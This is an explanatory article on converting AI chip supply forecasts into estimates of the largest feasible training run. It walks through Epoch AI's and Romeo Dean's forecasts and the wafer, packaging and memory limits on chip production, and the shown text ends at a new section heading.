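# Converting AI chip supply forecasts into estimates of the largest training run

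## What the conversion is and why forecasters make it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for months, and the semiconductor industry can make only a limited number of those chips each year. Forecasters therefore use estimates of future chip production to estimate the largest single run the chips could support, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, did in 2024 for the years to 2030. Governments are interested in these estimates too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 1e25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) operations to train.

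### Training runs and their size

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, computers have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text, compare the predictions with the real text, adjust the parameters slightly to improve the predictions, and repeat with new text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For most of the run, each adjustment used about 16 million tokens, which makes a little over a million adjustments in all. They have to happen in order because each starts from the result of the last, so the chips in a run must keep exchanging results over a fast network.

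Next-token prediction on this scale is called pretraining. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of text but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers follow pretraining with post-training, in which they tune the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding. In one post-training method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Meta chose simpler methods for Llama 3, saying that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Developers of later "reasoning" models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, have used reinforcement learning much more. A count that covers only pretraining, as Meta's does, therefore leaves out more of the training computation for a recent model than for Llama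 3.

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total computation in a run, not the rate per second, which is written FLOP/s. FLOP is a better unit than money or chip-hours for comparing runs from different years, because a dollar or a chip-hour provides more computation with each new generation of chip. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the convention of counting only the computation used to train the final version of a system, which excludes experiments and abandoned runs.

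For a model whose design the developer has published, anyone can work out the count without knowing anything about the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, explains the rule. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a prediction costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again, for a total of 6. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives

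6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

which is the figure Meta reported. A finer count by Nvidia, which includes the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, comes to about 2.65e12 FLOP per token for this model, and over the same 15.6 trillion tokens that would make 4.1e25. "About 4e25" covers both.

Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, which splits easily into pieces that a chip can compute in parallel. An accelerator is a processor built for that kind of work. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon's are called Trainium. The Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3.1, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s (9.89e14) with 16-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

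### Why start from chip supply

Forecasters need an indirect estimate because developers mostly do not disclose how large their training runs are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose, lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the index by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about training compute.

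Outsiders fill the gap with estimates of uneven quality. Epoch AI's list of models released up to about mid-2025 includes 33 that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. For several of them, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, Epoch had to infer training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch gave no estimates for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because benchmark scores are a poor guide to training compute when a model also uses a lot of compute when answering.

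Chips are easier to track than training runs because they are physical goods that pass through a few large manufacturers, several of which report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of its findings, includes an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. No comparable quarterly figure exists for training runs. Chip supply also changes slowly. A plant for packaging chips or stacking memory takes a long time to plan, build and equip, so next year's output depends heavily on decisions that manufacturers have already made. The records are incomplete, however. Epoch AI's researchers noted in 2024 that Google had published little about its TPU production, and they could estimate Google's stock of computing power only to within a factor of three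 or four.

Forecasters also have a historical reason to make the conversion. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the main cause of growth in the largest training runs since 2018 has probably been more chips per cluster, ahead of longer runs and faster chips. A forecast of chip supply therefore helps them estimate the input that has probably mattered most.

An estimate based on chip supply accounts for limits that are left out when forecasters simply extend the past trend in run sizes. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI put that trend at about 4x a year. But it estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the largest run would grow relative to chip supply by a factor of 1.6 each year, or about ten in five years. Developers could make up some of the difference by training for longer or using a larger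 share of their chips for a single run, but a run cannot use more than all the chips or last forever.

Chip supply limits the size of the largest training run, but it doesn't determine whether any developer will want to train one that large. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described how the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 added to doubts about ever larger pretraining runs. A developer with those doubts may buy just as many chips and use them for something else.

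### The chain

The whole conversion fits in one line:

**run FLOP = world capacity in service × developer share × run share × peak rate per chip × MFU × seconds**

World capacity in service is the number of accelerators running in data centres, counted in H100 equivalents (the number of H100s with the same total specified peak rate). It excludes chips in storage or waiting for electricity. Developer share is the fraction of that capacity in one developer's fleet, owned or rented. Run share is the fraction of the fleet used for the training run while it lasts; the rest serves customers, runs experiments or generates data. The product of these three is the number of chips used for the run, in H100 equivalents.

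The other three factors turn chips into operations. Since the chips are counted in H100 equivalents, the peak rate is the H100's. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the useful training work the chips do divided by the work they could do at their peak rate in the same time. It is always well below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The last factor is the length of the run in seconds.

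Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million H100 equivalents are in service, one developer has 10% of them, and it uses a fifth of its share, or 200,000 chips, for a single run. With a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s per chip and an MFU of 40%, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs 200,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 8.64e6, or about 6.8e26 FLOP. The result is proportional to each input, so doubling any one of them doubles it.

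The second half of the chain, which converts chips into training compute, is older than the first. In a 2022 guide to estimating the compute of published models, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues calculated compute as training time × number of cores × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate, and suggested a utilization rate of 30% for large language models. Their method starts from a completed run with a known number of chips. A supply forecaster doesn't have that number and estimates it using the first three factors in the chain.

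Network limits are missing from the formula on purpose. Each factor in the chain moves the result whatever its value, while a limit on how many chips a network can join together changes nothing until a run reaches it. It therefore enters as a ceiling:

chips in the run = the smaller of (world capacity × developer share × run share) and (the most chips that can train one model together)

If the largest workable network in the invented example held 300,000 chips, the answer would stay at 200,000. If it held 150,000, the answer would be 150,000, and making more chips would not raise it. The network did not limit Meta's Llama 3.1 run, which used at most about 16,000 H100s from a cluster that joined about 24,000 in one building. Epoch AI likewise treated communication delays between chips as an upper bound on the size of a run.

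### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a small training run by the standards of December 2026, but enough of its inputs are public to test the second half of the conversion. Epoch AI says it was trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days.

- 16,000 chips × 9.89e14 FLOP/s = 1.58e19 FLOP/s
- 72 days × 86,400 seconds = 6.22e6 seconds
- 1.58e19 × 6.22e6 = 9.8e25 FLOP at full use

The run itself came to about 4e25 FLOP, so the chips delivered roughly 40% of what they could have done on paper.

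That agrees with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, in which Meta reported an MFU between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of pretraining. The chip count needs a small correction, because Meta reported using "up to 16K" H100s, and one of the configurations the paper lists used 8,192 chips while the others used 16,384.

The 72 days are less certain. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page that carries Meta's published details for the model family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. On 16,384 chips, that is 78 days, which lowers the implied utilization to about 35%. Lost time probably explains most of the difference. Meta's team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reported that just over 90% of the time went to useful training. Reducing an MFU of 38–43% by a tenth gives 34–39%, a range that includes 35%. A forecaster who combines an MFU measured while the chips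 were running with the full number of calendar days will therefore overstate the run's compute, in this case by up to a tenth.

A worse mistake, and an easy one to make, is using the wrong peak rate. Nvidia's H100 product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure above, with an asterisk. The higher rate applies only when half the numbers in a grid are zeros in a regular pattern, which large training runs do not normally exploit. Using 1,979 would make Llama's utilization appear to be 20%, and a forecaster who combined that peak with an ordinary MFU of 40% would predict a run twice its true size.

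### The error factor

For Llama, the public inputs agree to within about 15%. A forecast of a future run is less precise, since each factor adds its own uncertainty. Because the factors are multiplied together, it makes sense to state that uncertainty as a ratio. The error factor is the number k for which a 90% interval runs from the median divided by k to the median times k.

A forecast of 200,000 chips with an error factor of 2 means the forecaster thinks it 90% likely that the true number lies between 100,000 and 400,000. An error factor of 1 would mean no uncertainty. When a source gives a 90% range without a median, one can recover both the median and the error factor if the range is roughly symmetrical in ratio. Multiplying the two ends of the range and taking the square root gives the median. Dividing the high end by the low end and taking the square root gives the error factor. Here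 400,000 divided by 100,000 is 4, and its square root is 2.

Epoch AI grades the entries in its model database in the same way. A "Confident" value has an error factor of 3, meaning its 90% interval runs from a third of the value to three times the value. The error factor is 10 for a "Likely" value and 31 for a "Speculative" one. The "Confident" interval is wider than necessary for a run like Llama 3.1, whose size Meta published. The "Speculative" interval spans a factor of nearly a thousand from end to end, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes.

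Sevilla and colleagues suggested a utilization of 30% in 2022. Multiplying Llama's 9.8e25 FLOP by 30% gives 2.9e25 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 1.3. An error factor of 1.3 or more on utilization would have covered the difference. Each step of the chain below ends with its own error factor.

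## Two published forecasts, step by step

Two forecasts that start from chips include enough of their inputs for a reader to redo the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates the largest training run that would be feasible in 2030. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) covers the runs he expected one leading company to carry out by the end of 2027. It accompanies AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress.

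### Epoch AI's forecast from chips

Epoch AI began by estimating the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2024. It added up H100s, older Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, relying mostly on analysts' shipment estimates and Nvidia's revenue, and got 1.5 to 3.5 million H100e. Its ranges are 80% intervals, and the geometric mean of this one's endpoints is 2.3 million.

The stock then grows because factories make more chips each year and because each new chip is faster. Epoch expected the number of chips produced to grow by 30–100% a year. That matched the expansion it foresaw in two bottlenecks: CoWoS, the process that the chipmaker TSMC uses to join processors and memory into one accelerator, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. It put the gain in speed per chip at 44% a year. The midpoint of the production range is growth of 1.61×, and 1.61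 × 1.44 is about 2.32× a year. Over the six years to the start of 2030, that gives

2.3 million × 2.32⁶ ≈ 360 million H100e

This calculation is a shortcut because it assumes that the stock grows at the same rate as production, which is true only if production was already growing about that fast. Epoch's model instead adds up production year by year. Counting to the end of 2030 would multiply the answer by another 2.3.

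The next step is to estimate the share of the stock that one run can use. Epoch estimated that Google had the largest fleet at the start of 2024, with 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e, or about 33% of the world total (20–50%). It assumed that 80% of such a fleet would be available for training, so one run could use 26% of the stock (33% × 80%), with a range of 16–40%. Multiplying 360 million chips by 26% gives about 93 million, close to Epoch's published median of 100 million.

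In the main text, Epoch assumes that one developer has 10–40% of the world's chips and uses 80% of those for training. Multiplying the geometric mean of that range, 20%, by 80% gives 16%, which lowers the answer to about 57 million chips. The 26% in Epoch's appendix already includes the 80% and reproduces the published figure more closely.

To turn chips into operations, Epoch used a peak of 2e15 FLOP/s per H100, the rate for 8-bit numbers, because it expected developers to have switched to 8-bit training by 2030. It used a utilization of 40% in its worked examples and assumed runs of two to nine months. The midpoint of those durations is 4.2 months, or 1.12e7 seconds:

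100 million × 2e15 × 0.4 × 1.12e7 ≈ 9e29 FLOP

That is the published median. At the 16-bit rate, the same chips would manage half as much.

Epoch's 80% intervals are 20 million to 400 million chips and 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. Each end of the FLOP interval is a factor of about 7 from the geometric midpoint. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the error factor for a 90% interval is 7^1.28, or about 12. The 90% error factor for the number of chips is about 7.

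To get these ranges, Epoch repeatedly drew a random value for each input from a distribution and multiplied the values together. It also correlated some of the inputs. Run duration, for example, has a correlation of −0.7 with improvements in chip efficiency, since slow hardware progress gives developers less reason to finish quickly. Duration also has a correlation of +0.5 with growth in chip production. Epoch's stated reason is that developers who are short of chips will train for longer, but that would make the correlation negative. The positive correlation widens the final range.

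The 80% share for training comes from Epoch AI's argument that developers should use about as much computing power to train models as to serve them. Suppose they use one unit for each in 2029, and training then grows 4× a year. In 2030 they use four units for training and one for serving the 2029 models, so training gets 80%. This assumes that training can keep growing 4× a year, which is the question Epoch set out to answer. With 2× growth, the same argument gives 67%. Using 80% for the largest run also assumes that all training compute goes to one run, because the argument doesn't cover how developers divide it among several models and experiments.

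### The same forecast from electricity

Epoch's headline estimate came from a separate calculation based on electricity. It put the capacity of US data centres at about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 and expected it to grow about 15% a year, to roughly 90 GW by 2030. Other work would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. One training run could use 26% of the AI capacity, or about 8 GW.

An H100 needs about 1,700 watts once its share of the server, the network and the cooling is included, so 8 GW would run 4.7 million H100s. Epoch expected chips to do about four times as much computation per watt by 2030, which makes 19 million H100e. With the same 8-bit rate, utilization and duration as before:

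19 million × 2e15 × 0.4 × 1.12e7 ≈ 1.7e29 FLOP

Epoch forecast that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was a tighter limit than chip supply, which alone would have allowed 9e29 FLOP, and the limits from network delay and bandwidth were higher still. Quoting 9e29 as Epoch's forecast for 2030 therefore leaves out the power limit.

The 8 GW electricity estimate is fragile because the capacity left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. Epoch considered growth of 10–30% a year plausible for data centres as a whole. At 10%, total capacity reaches 71 GW and AI gets 12 GW, while at 30%, the total reaches 193 GW and AI gets 134 GW. One run gets 26% of AI's capacity, which is 3 GW in the first case and 35 GW in the second. Epoch's published range, which also allows for other uncertainties, is 2 to 45 GW and 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, an error factor of about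 19.

The two estimates are also not independent. Epoch had better data on chips than on power, so it used Google's share of the world's chips to approximate the leading developer's share of the power. If the 26% share is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same ratio, so their agreement is not evidence that the share is right.

### Dean's forecast for AI 2027

Dean also split growth in the world's stock into more chips and better chips. Packaging and memory limit growth in the total area of AI chips produced to 1.65× a year, and performance for a given area grows 1.35× a year, for a combined rate of about 2.25×. The stock goes from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

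Dean's developer share is the fraction of the world's AI chips that a company uses for AI development, whoever owns them. OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world total. Dean expected the leading company's share to reach 15–20% three years later and used OpenAI at 20% as the example. The share grows 1.5× a year in one chart caption but 1.4× a year in the section on training runs, a difference of 1.2× over three years.

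The last step before calculating operations is to estimate the share of the company's computing used for training. Dean put this at 40% from 2024 to 2026, with most of the rest used to serve customers, generate training data and run experiments. The training share falls to 20% in 2027 because, in the scenario, AI systems do much of the research and need chips for experiments.

For Agent-1, one of the scenario's fictional models, 18 million chips × 9% × 40% leaves 648,000 on training. The peak is 1e15 FLOP/s, the 16-bit rate, and July 2025 to February 2026 is eight months, or 2.1e7 seconds. At 30% utilization:

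648,000 × 1e15 × 0.3 × 2.1e7 ≈ 4.1e27 FLOP

Dean's table has 4e27. The other rows work the same way, counting the first and last months in full:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Developer share | Share on training | Published FLOP | At 30% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024–May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1e27 | 1.5e27 | 2.0e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025–Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4e27 | 4.1e27 | 5.5e27 |
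| Agent-2 | Apr 2026–Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2e28 | 1.8e28 | 2.4e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar–Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | +1e28 | 1.1e28 | 1.5e28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug–Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | +1e28 | 1.1e28 | 1.5e28 |

The plus signs are there because Dean expected no large pretraining runs in 2027. Agent-3 and Agent-4 come from further training of the large model from 2026.

The table has two right-hand columns because Dean gives utilization as 40% in a chart caption and 30% in the table of how the company uses its chips. The 30% figure fits the published runs better. A note gives a third version, with 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. Dean splits training evenly between the two for 2025, so this version averages 27.5%, which also rounds to 4e27 for Agent-1. Using the caption's 40% would give an estimate a third higher than using 30%.

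A larger problem is that Dean's table assigns all of the company's training computation in those eight months to one model, leaving none for any others. The 40% includes both pretraining and post-training, so only about 2e27 of Agent-1's 4e27 is pretraining.

Dean's account of 2024 suggests how much this matters. OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100e that year, and 40% of those for 12 months comes to 1.2 million chip-months. Dean called this consistent with one pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on another 100,000 for two and a half months. But those add up to only 650,000 chip-months, a little over half the total. If the rest went to other models, the table overstates the largest run by nearly a factor of two.

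Dean published single values, rounded to one digit, so there is no interval to turn into an error factor. Instead, Dean labels the sections on production and on who has the chips "uncertain but informed", and the section on how a company uses them "a best guess not an informed forecast". Dean labels the training-run section "informed" again, although it multiplies by the 40% from the best-guess section.

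### Where the two forecasts disagree

| Input | Epoch AI, for 2030 | Dean, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the start of 2024 | 1.5–3.5M H100e | 4M H100e |
| Growth in number or area of chips | 30–100% a year | 65% a year |
| Growth in performance | 44% a year per chip | 35% a year for a given area |
| Developer share | 33% (20–50%), fixed | 6% rising to 18% |
| Share of fleet on training | 80%, fixed | 40% falling to 20% |
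| Peak rate per H100 | 2e15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 1e15 FLOP/s (16-bit) |
| Utilization | 40% | 30% or 40% |
| Duration | 2–9 months | 5–12 months |

The two forecasts have similar growth rates for the world's stock of AI chips, at 2.32× and 2.25× a year. Their estimates of the starting stock differ more. Dean's estimate of 4 million H100e is above the top of Epoch's range and 1.7 times its midpoint.

The forecasts disagree mainly in the middle of the chain, on developer share times training share. In Dean's table, this product stays between 2.4% and 5% for every model, because the company's share of the world's chips rises while the part it uses for training falls. Epoch's equivalent is 26%. Much of the gap comes from what each forecaster counts as one developer's fleet. Epoch counted all of Google's TPUs. Dean put Google's fleet at 21% of the world total at the end of 2024 but thought only about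 30% of it was used for advanced AI, with most of the rest running workloads such as recommendation systems. That cuts Google's share to 6%.

Applying Epoch's other inputs to Dean's 18 million chips for Agent-1 gives a training run of about 4e28 FLOP, ten times Dean's figure, from the same world stock. The estimate rises by a factor of 7 because the run uses a larger share of the chips, by a factor of 2 because it uses 8-bit arithmetic, and by a factor of 1.3 because utilization is higher. The shorter run lowers it by a factor of 1.9.

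The forecasts differ partly because they have different purposes. Epoch wanted to know what a determined developer could do, so it reasonably assumed the developer would put most of its chips into one run. Dean was estimating what a company would do while also serving customers and running experiments. Epoch's figure works better as a ceiling, and a forecaster estimating the most likely size of the largest run should start from something closer to Dean's.

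Only the peak rate, which comes from a specification sheet, is a clean measurement. The starting stock is the next most reliable input, since it is based on shipment and revenue figures. The growth rates are extrapolated from past trends and manufacturers' plans. The share of a fleet that goes to training is mostly guesswork in both forecasts. Epoch's 80% comes from a theoretical argument, and Dean's 40% comes from a judgement about OpenAI.

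Both forecasters also hold constant some quantities that change over time. Epoch applied Google's early-2024 share to 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later found that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, but cautioned that the evidence was too thin to establish a stable trend. Dean let the developer share rise but kept the training share at 40% for three years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, after giving a higher share to research and development in 2024.

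Both forecasts use a constant growth rate. Growth slows in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection that draws on Dean's. Annual growth in the power capacity of AI data centres falls from about 2.2× to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the finest patterns on chips are in short supply. Capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Five years at a steady 2.2× would give about four times as much, so assuming constant growth can cause a large error in a forecast that long.

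### Starting from money

Another way to make the forecast is to ask what developers will spend. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected the number of models above various sizes, and its first step was to estimate the largest run of each year:

run FLOP = hardware spending × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds

The calculation omits world capacity, developer share and run share because the spending figure covers only the cluster used for the run. The FLOP/s per dollar figure includes utilization.

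Epoch AI put the largest cluster at about $3 billion at the start of 2025 and $200 billion by 2030. It took an H100 in mid-2023 to deliver about 5e14 FLOP/s in practice, which could mean 16-bit training at 50% utilization or 8-bit at 25%. With servers and networking the chip cost $24,000–48,000, and the midpoint is $34,000. That buys about 1.5e10 FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch expected the figure to improve 1.3× a year, so after six and a half years it is about 8e10. Runs start at 100 days in 2025 and lengthen by 13% a year, which makes 184 days, or 1.6e7 seconds, in 2030:

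$200 billion × 8e10 × 1.6e7 ≈ 2.6e29 FLOP

A cluster that fast would equal about 32 million H100e, between the 19 million from Epoch's power estimate and the 100 million from its chip estimate.

Almost all the uncertainty is in the spending. In Epoch's conservative scenario, developers finish what they are already building and then stop expanding, and the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion. In its aggressive scenario, that cluster costs $1 trillion. With everything else the same, the largest training run would be about 4e28 FLOP in the first case and 1.3e30 in the second. Epoch based the scenarios on past trends and announced projects, and checked them against the guesses of 13 of its staff.

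This method has the advantage of including the decision to spend, which a chip forecast assumes has already been made. Epoch's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, counts investor sentiment and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for a break in the growth trend. Epoch tested its model-count method on past data, and its two-year predictions were off by about five models on average. But Epoch made those predictions by extending the trend in training compute, so the result is little evidence of whether anyone can predict spending.

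Supply still affects the spending forecast. Epoch puts historical growth in spending on the largest cluster at about 3× a year, but going from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years is only 2.3× a year. Part of the difference comes from a correction for limited power. Epoch first projected about $300 billion for 2030, then added up the power needed to train all its projected models, which together take about five times as much computation as the largest one. The total was more than it thought the world could supply for training, so it cut the figure to $200 billion. In the aggressive scenario, it cut $2 trillion to $1 trillion for the same reason, but training alone would still need about 700 GW, while Epoch expected around 100 GW for all AI in 2030.

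## From wafers, packaging and memory to finished chips

Epoch AI in 2024 and Dean in 2025 both expected packaging and memory to limit the production of AI chips, but by March 2026 industry analysts were describing a shortage of the wafers that processors are cut from. To estimate how many AI chips the industry can make, a forecaster has to convert the supply of each input into a number of chips and find which input allows the fewest.

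### How an accelerator is made

An accelerator's processor starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. The wafer is then cut into rectangles called dies. TSMC's manufacturing processes have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area, though the numbers no longer measure anything in particular. Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) use the 5 nm family. Its Rubin chips, which started shipping in 2026, use 3 nm.

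Some dies have defects. In the documentation for its dataset of AI chip components, Epoch AI puts the yield, the share of dies that work, at 50–85% for advanced processes, and lower for larger dies. The machines that print the circuits can expose only about 858 mm² at a time, which limits the size of a die. AI processors are about as large as this limit, known as the reticle limit, allows; the H200's die covers 814 mm². Blackwell chips get around the limit by joining two dies.

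The processor also needs HBM close by, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory dies. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM and a B300 has 288 GB.

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Interposers are also made on 300 mm wafers, so analysts state packaging capacity in wafers per month. These wafers are separate from the logic wafers that carry the processors. If packaging fails, the attached processor and memory are lost too.

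Every accelerator needs all three inputs, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The number of chips the industry can make is the smallest of these:

- logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- HBM supply in dollars × packaging yield ÷ (GB per chip × price per GB)

### Estimating the supply of each input

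Epoch AI's component model applies the same relationships in reverse. It starts from the number of chips sold, calculates the wafers, packaging and memory used to make them, and compares those amounts with estimates of total supply. Of these figures, a forecaster needs the supply estimates.

Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch assumes TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced capacity, which brings the world total to about 445,000. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated TSMC's shipments that quarter at 385,000. Epoch's figures were 4–13% above SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025, and Epoch suggests its fixed price per wafer may partly explain the difference.

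Assuming a fixed wafer price is a bigger problem in 2026. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that 3 nm prices were likely to rise 15% in the second half of the year. A forecaster who kept using $20,000 per wafer after such a rise would count 15% too many wafers. Price rises would also inflate estimates of wafer growth taken directly from TSMC's dollar sales, which the company expects to grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

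TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' figures for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them:

| Year-end | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 |

The midpoints for the ends of 2024 and 2025 are 37,500 and 70,000 wafers a month. Average capacity in 2025 was therefore about 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for the year. Multiplying the year-end figure by 12 gives 840,000, which is 30% too high. This is an easy mistake to make because news reports usually quote the year-end rate.

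Later reports put capacity at the end of 2026 well above Epoch's range. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites the research firm TrendForce's estimate of 120,000–140,000 wafers a month. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news story, gives 130,000. If capacity reaches 130,000, total output for 2026 would be about 1.2 million wafers, compared with 1.02 million using Epoch's midpoints.

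Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because the best public figures are estimates of market size. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split these totals into quarters, Epoch divides one supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. Epoch is more confident in the annual totals than in the quarterly figures. Measuring in dollars makes forecasting harder because a price rise looks the same as an increase in supply.

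### From CoWoS wafers to H200s

The H200 is a good example because its package is simple. Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by laying out the processor and memory on an interposer, allowing 11 × 11 mm for each memory stack, and counting how many interposers fit on a wafer with a 3 mm margin. The H200 has one processor die with three memory stacks on each side, which takes roughly 50 × 35 mm. In a regular grid, 28 interposers of that size fit on a wafer. Packaging yield for this type of CoWoS is 95–99%, so 97% is a reasonable middle value.

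Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, or about 15,600 a month. If all of them had gone into H200s:

15,600 × 12 × 28 × 0.97 ≈ 5.1 million chips

Nvidia sold about 3.8 million AI chips that year, according to Epoch AI's sales data: 2.7 million H100s and H200s, 1 million H20s (a slower Hopper chip for China) and 200,000 B200s. The calculation is a third too high because some of the wafers went into chips that Nvidia sold in early 2025 or into H20s that it could not sell, and because Blackwell chips, such as the B200, take up more of a wafer than Hopper chips.

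A B300 has two processor dies and eight memory stacks, which together cover about 1.7 times the area of an H200's die and six stacks. That leaves room for about 17 packages per wafer instead of 28. With that figure, it is possible to estimate how many chips the world's 2025 supply of each input could have made if all of it had gone into one type of chip:

| Input | Supply in 2025 | As H200s | As B300s |
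|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (5 nm family) | 2.4 million wafers | 98 million | 46 million |
| CoWoS | 645,000 wafers | 17.5 million | 9.9 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | 16 million | 7.3 million |

The table assumes 60 dies per logic wafer with a 70% yield, a packaging yield of 97% for the H200 and 90% for the B300, and HBM at $15 per GB. Epoch AI gives a range of $10–20 per GB, which would put the B300 memory figure between 5.5 million and 11 million. For the H200, the packaging and memory figures are too close to tell which would run out first. For the B300, memory is more likely to run out first, because each chip has twice as much of it as an H200. The scarcest input therefore depends partly on which chips the industry makes.

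### Why counting wafers goes wrong

Suppose a forecaster in 2024 had correctly predicted the number of CoWoS wafers in 2025 but assumed that every package would be the size of an H200's. If the industry then made only B300s, the forecast number of chips would be too high by a factor of 1.8, but the forecast computing power would be too low, because a B300's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic is about 2.5 times an H200's. After packaging losses, a wafer of H200s provides 27 H100e and a wafer of B300s about 38.

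The computing power of Google's chips also grew faster than the number shipped. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. A forecaster who needs H100e should therefore estimate computing power per wafer for each chip generation, instead of assuming a fixed number of chips per wafer.

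Packages will keep growing. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was already producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing others at nine and 14 times the limit, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the call by 张. The usable area of a 300 mm wafer is about 79 reticles, enough for at most 15 packages of the current largest size, eight of the next and five of the largest planned. The real numbers will be lower because rectangular packages leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. TSMC is also working on CoPoS, which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel. Once CoPoS is in use, CoWoS wafers per month will no longer measure all of TSMC's packaging capacity.

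They already leave out some of the world's packaging capacity. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) note in the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s intended for China, and that Google and Amazon have started using an alternative from Intel.

### Counting chips from revenue

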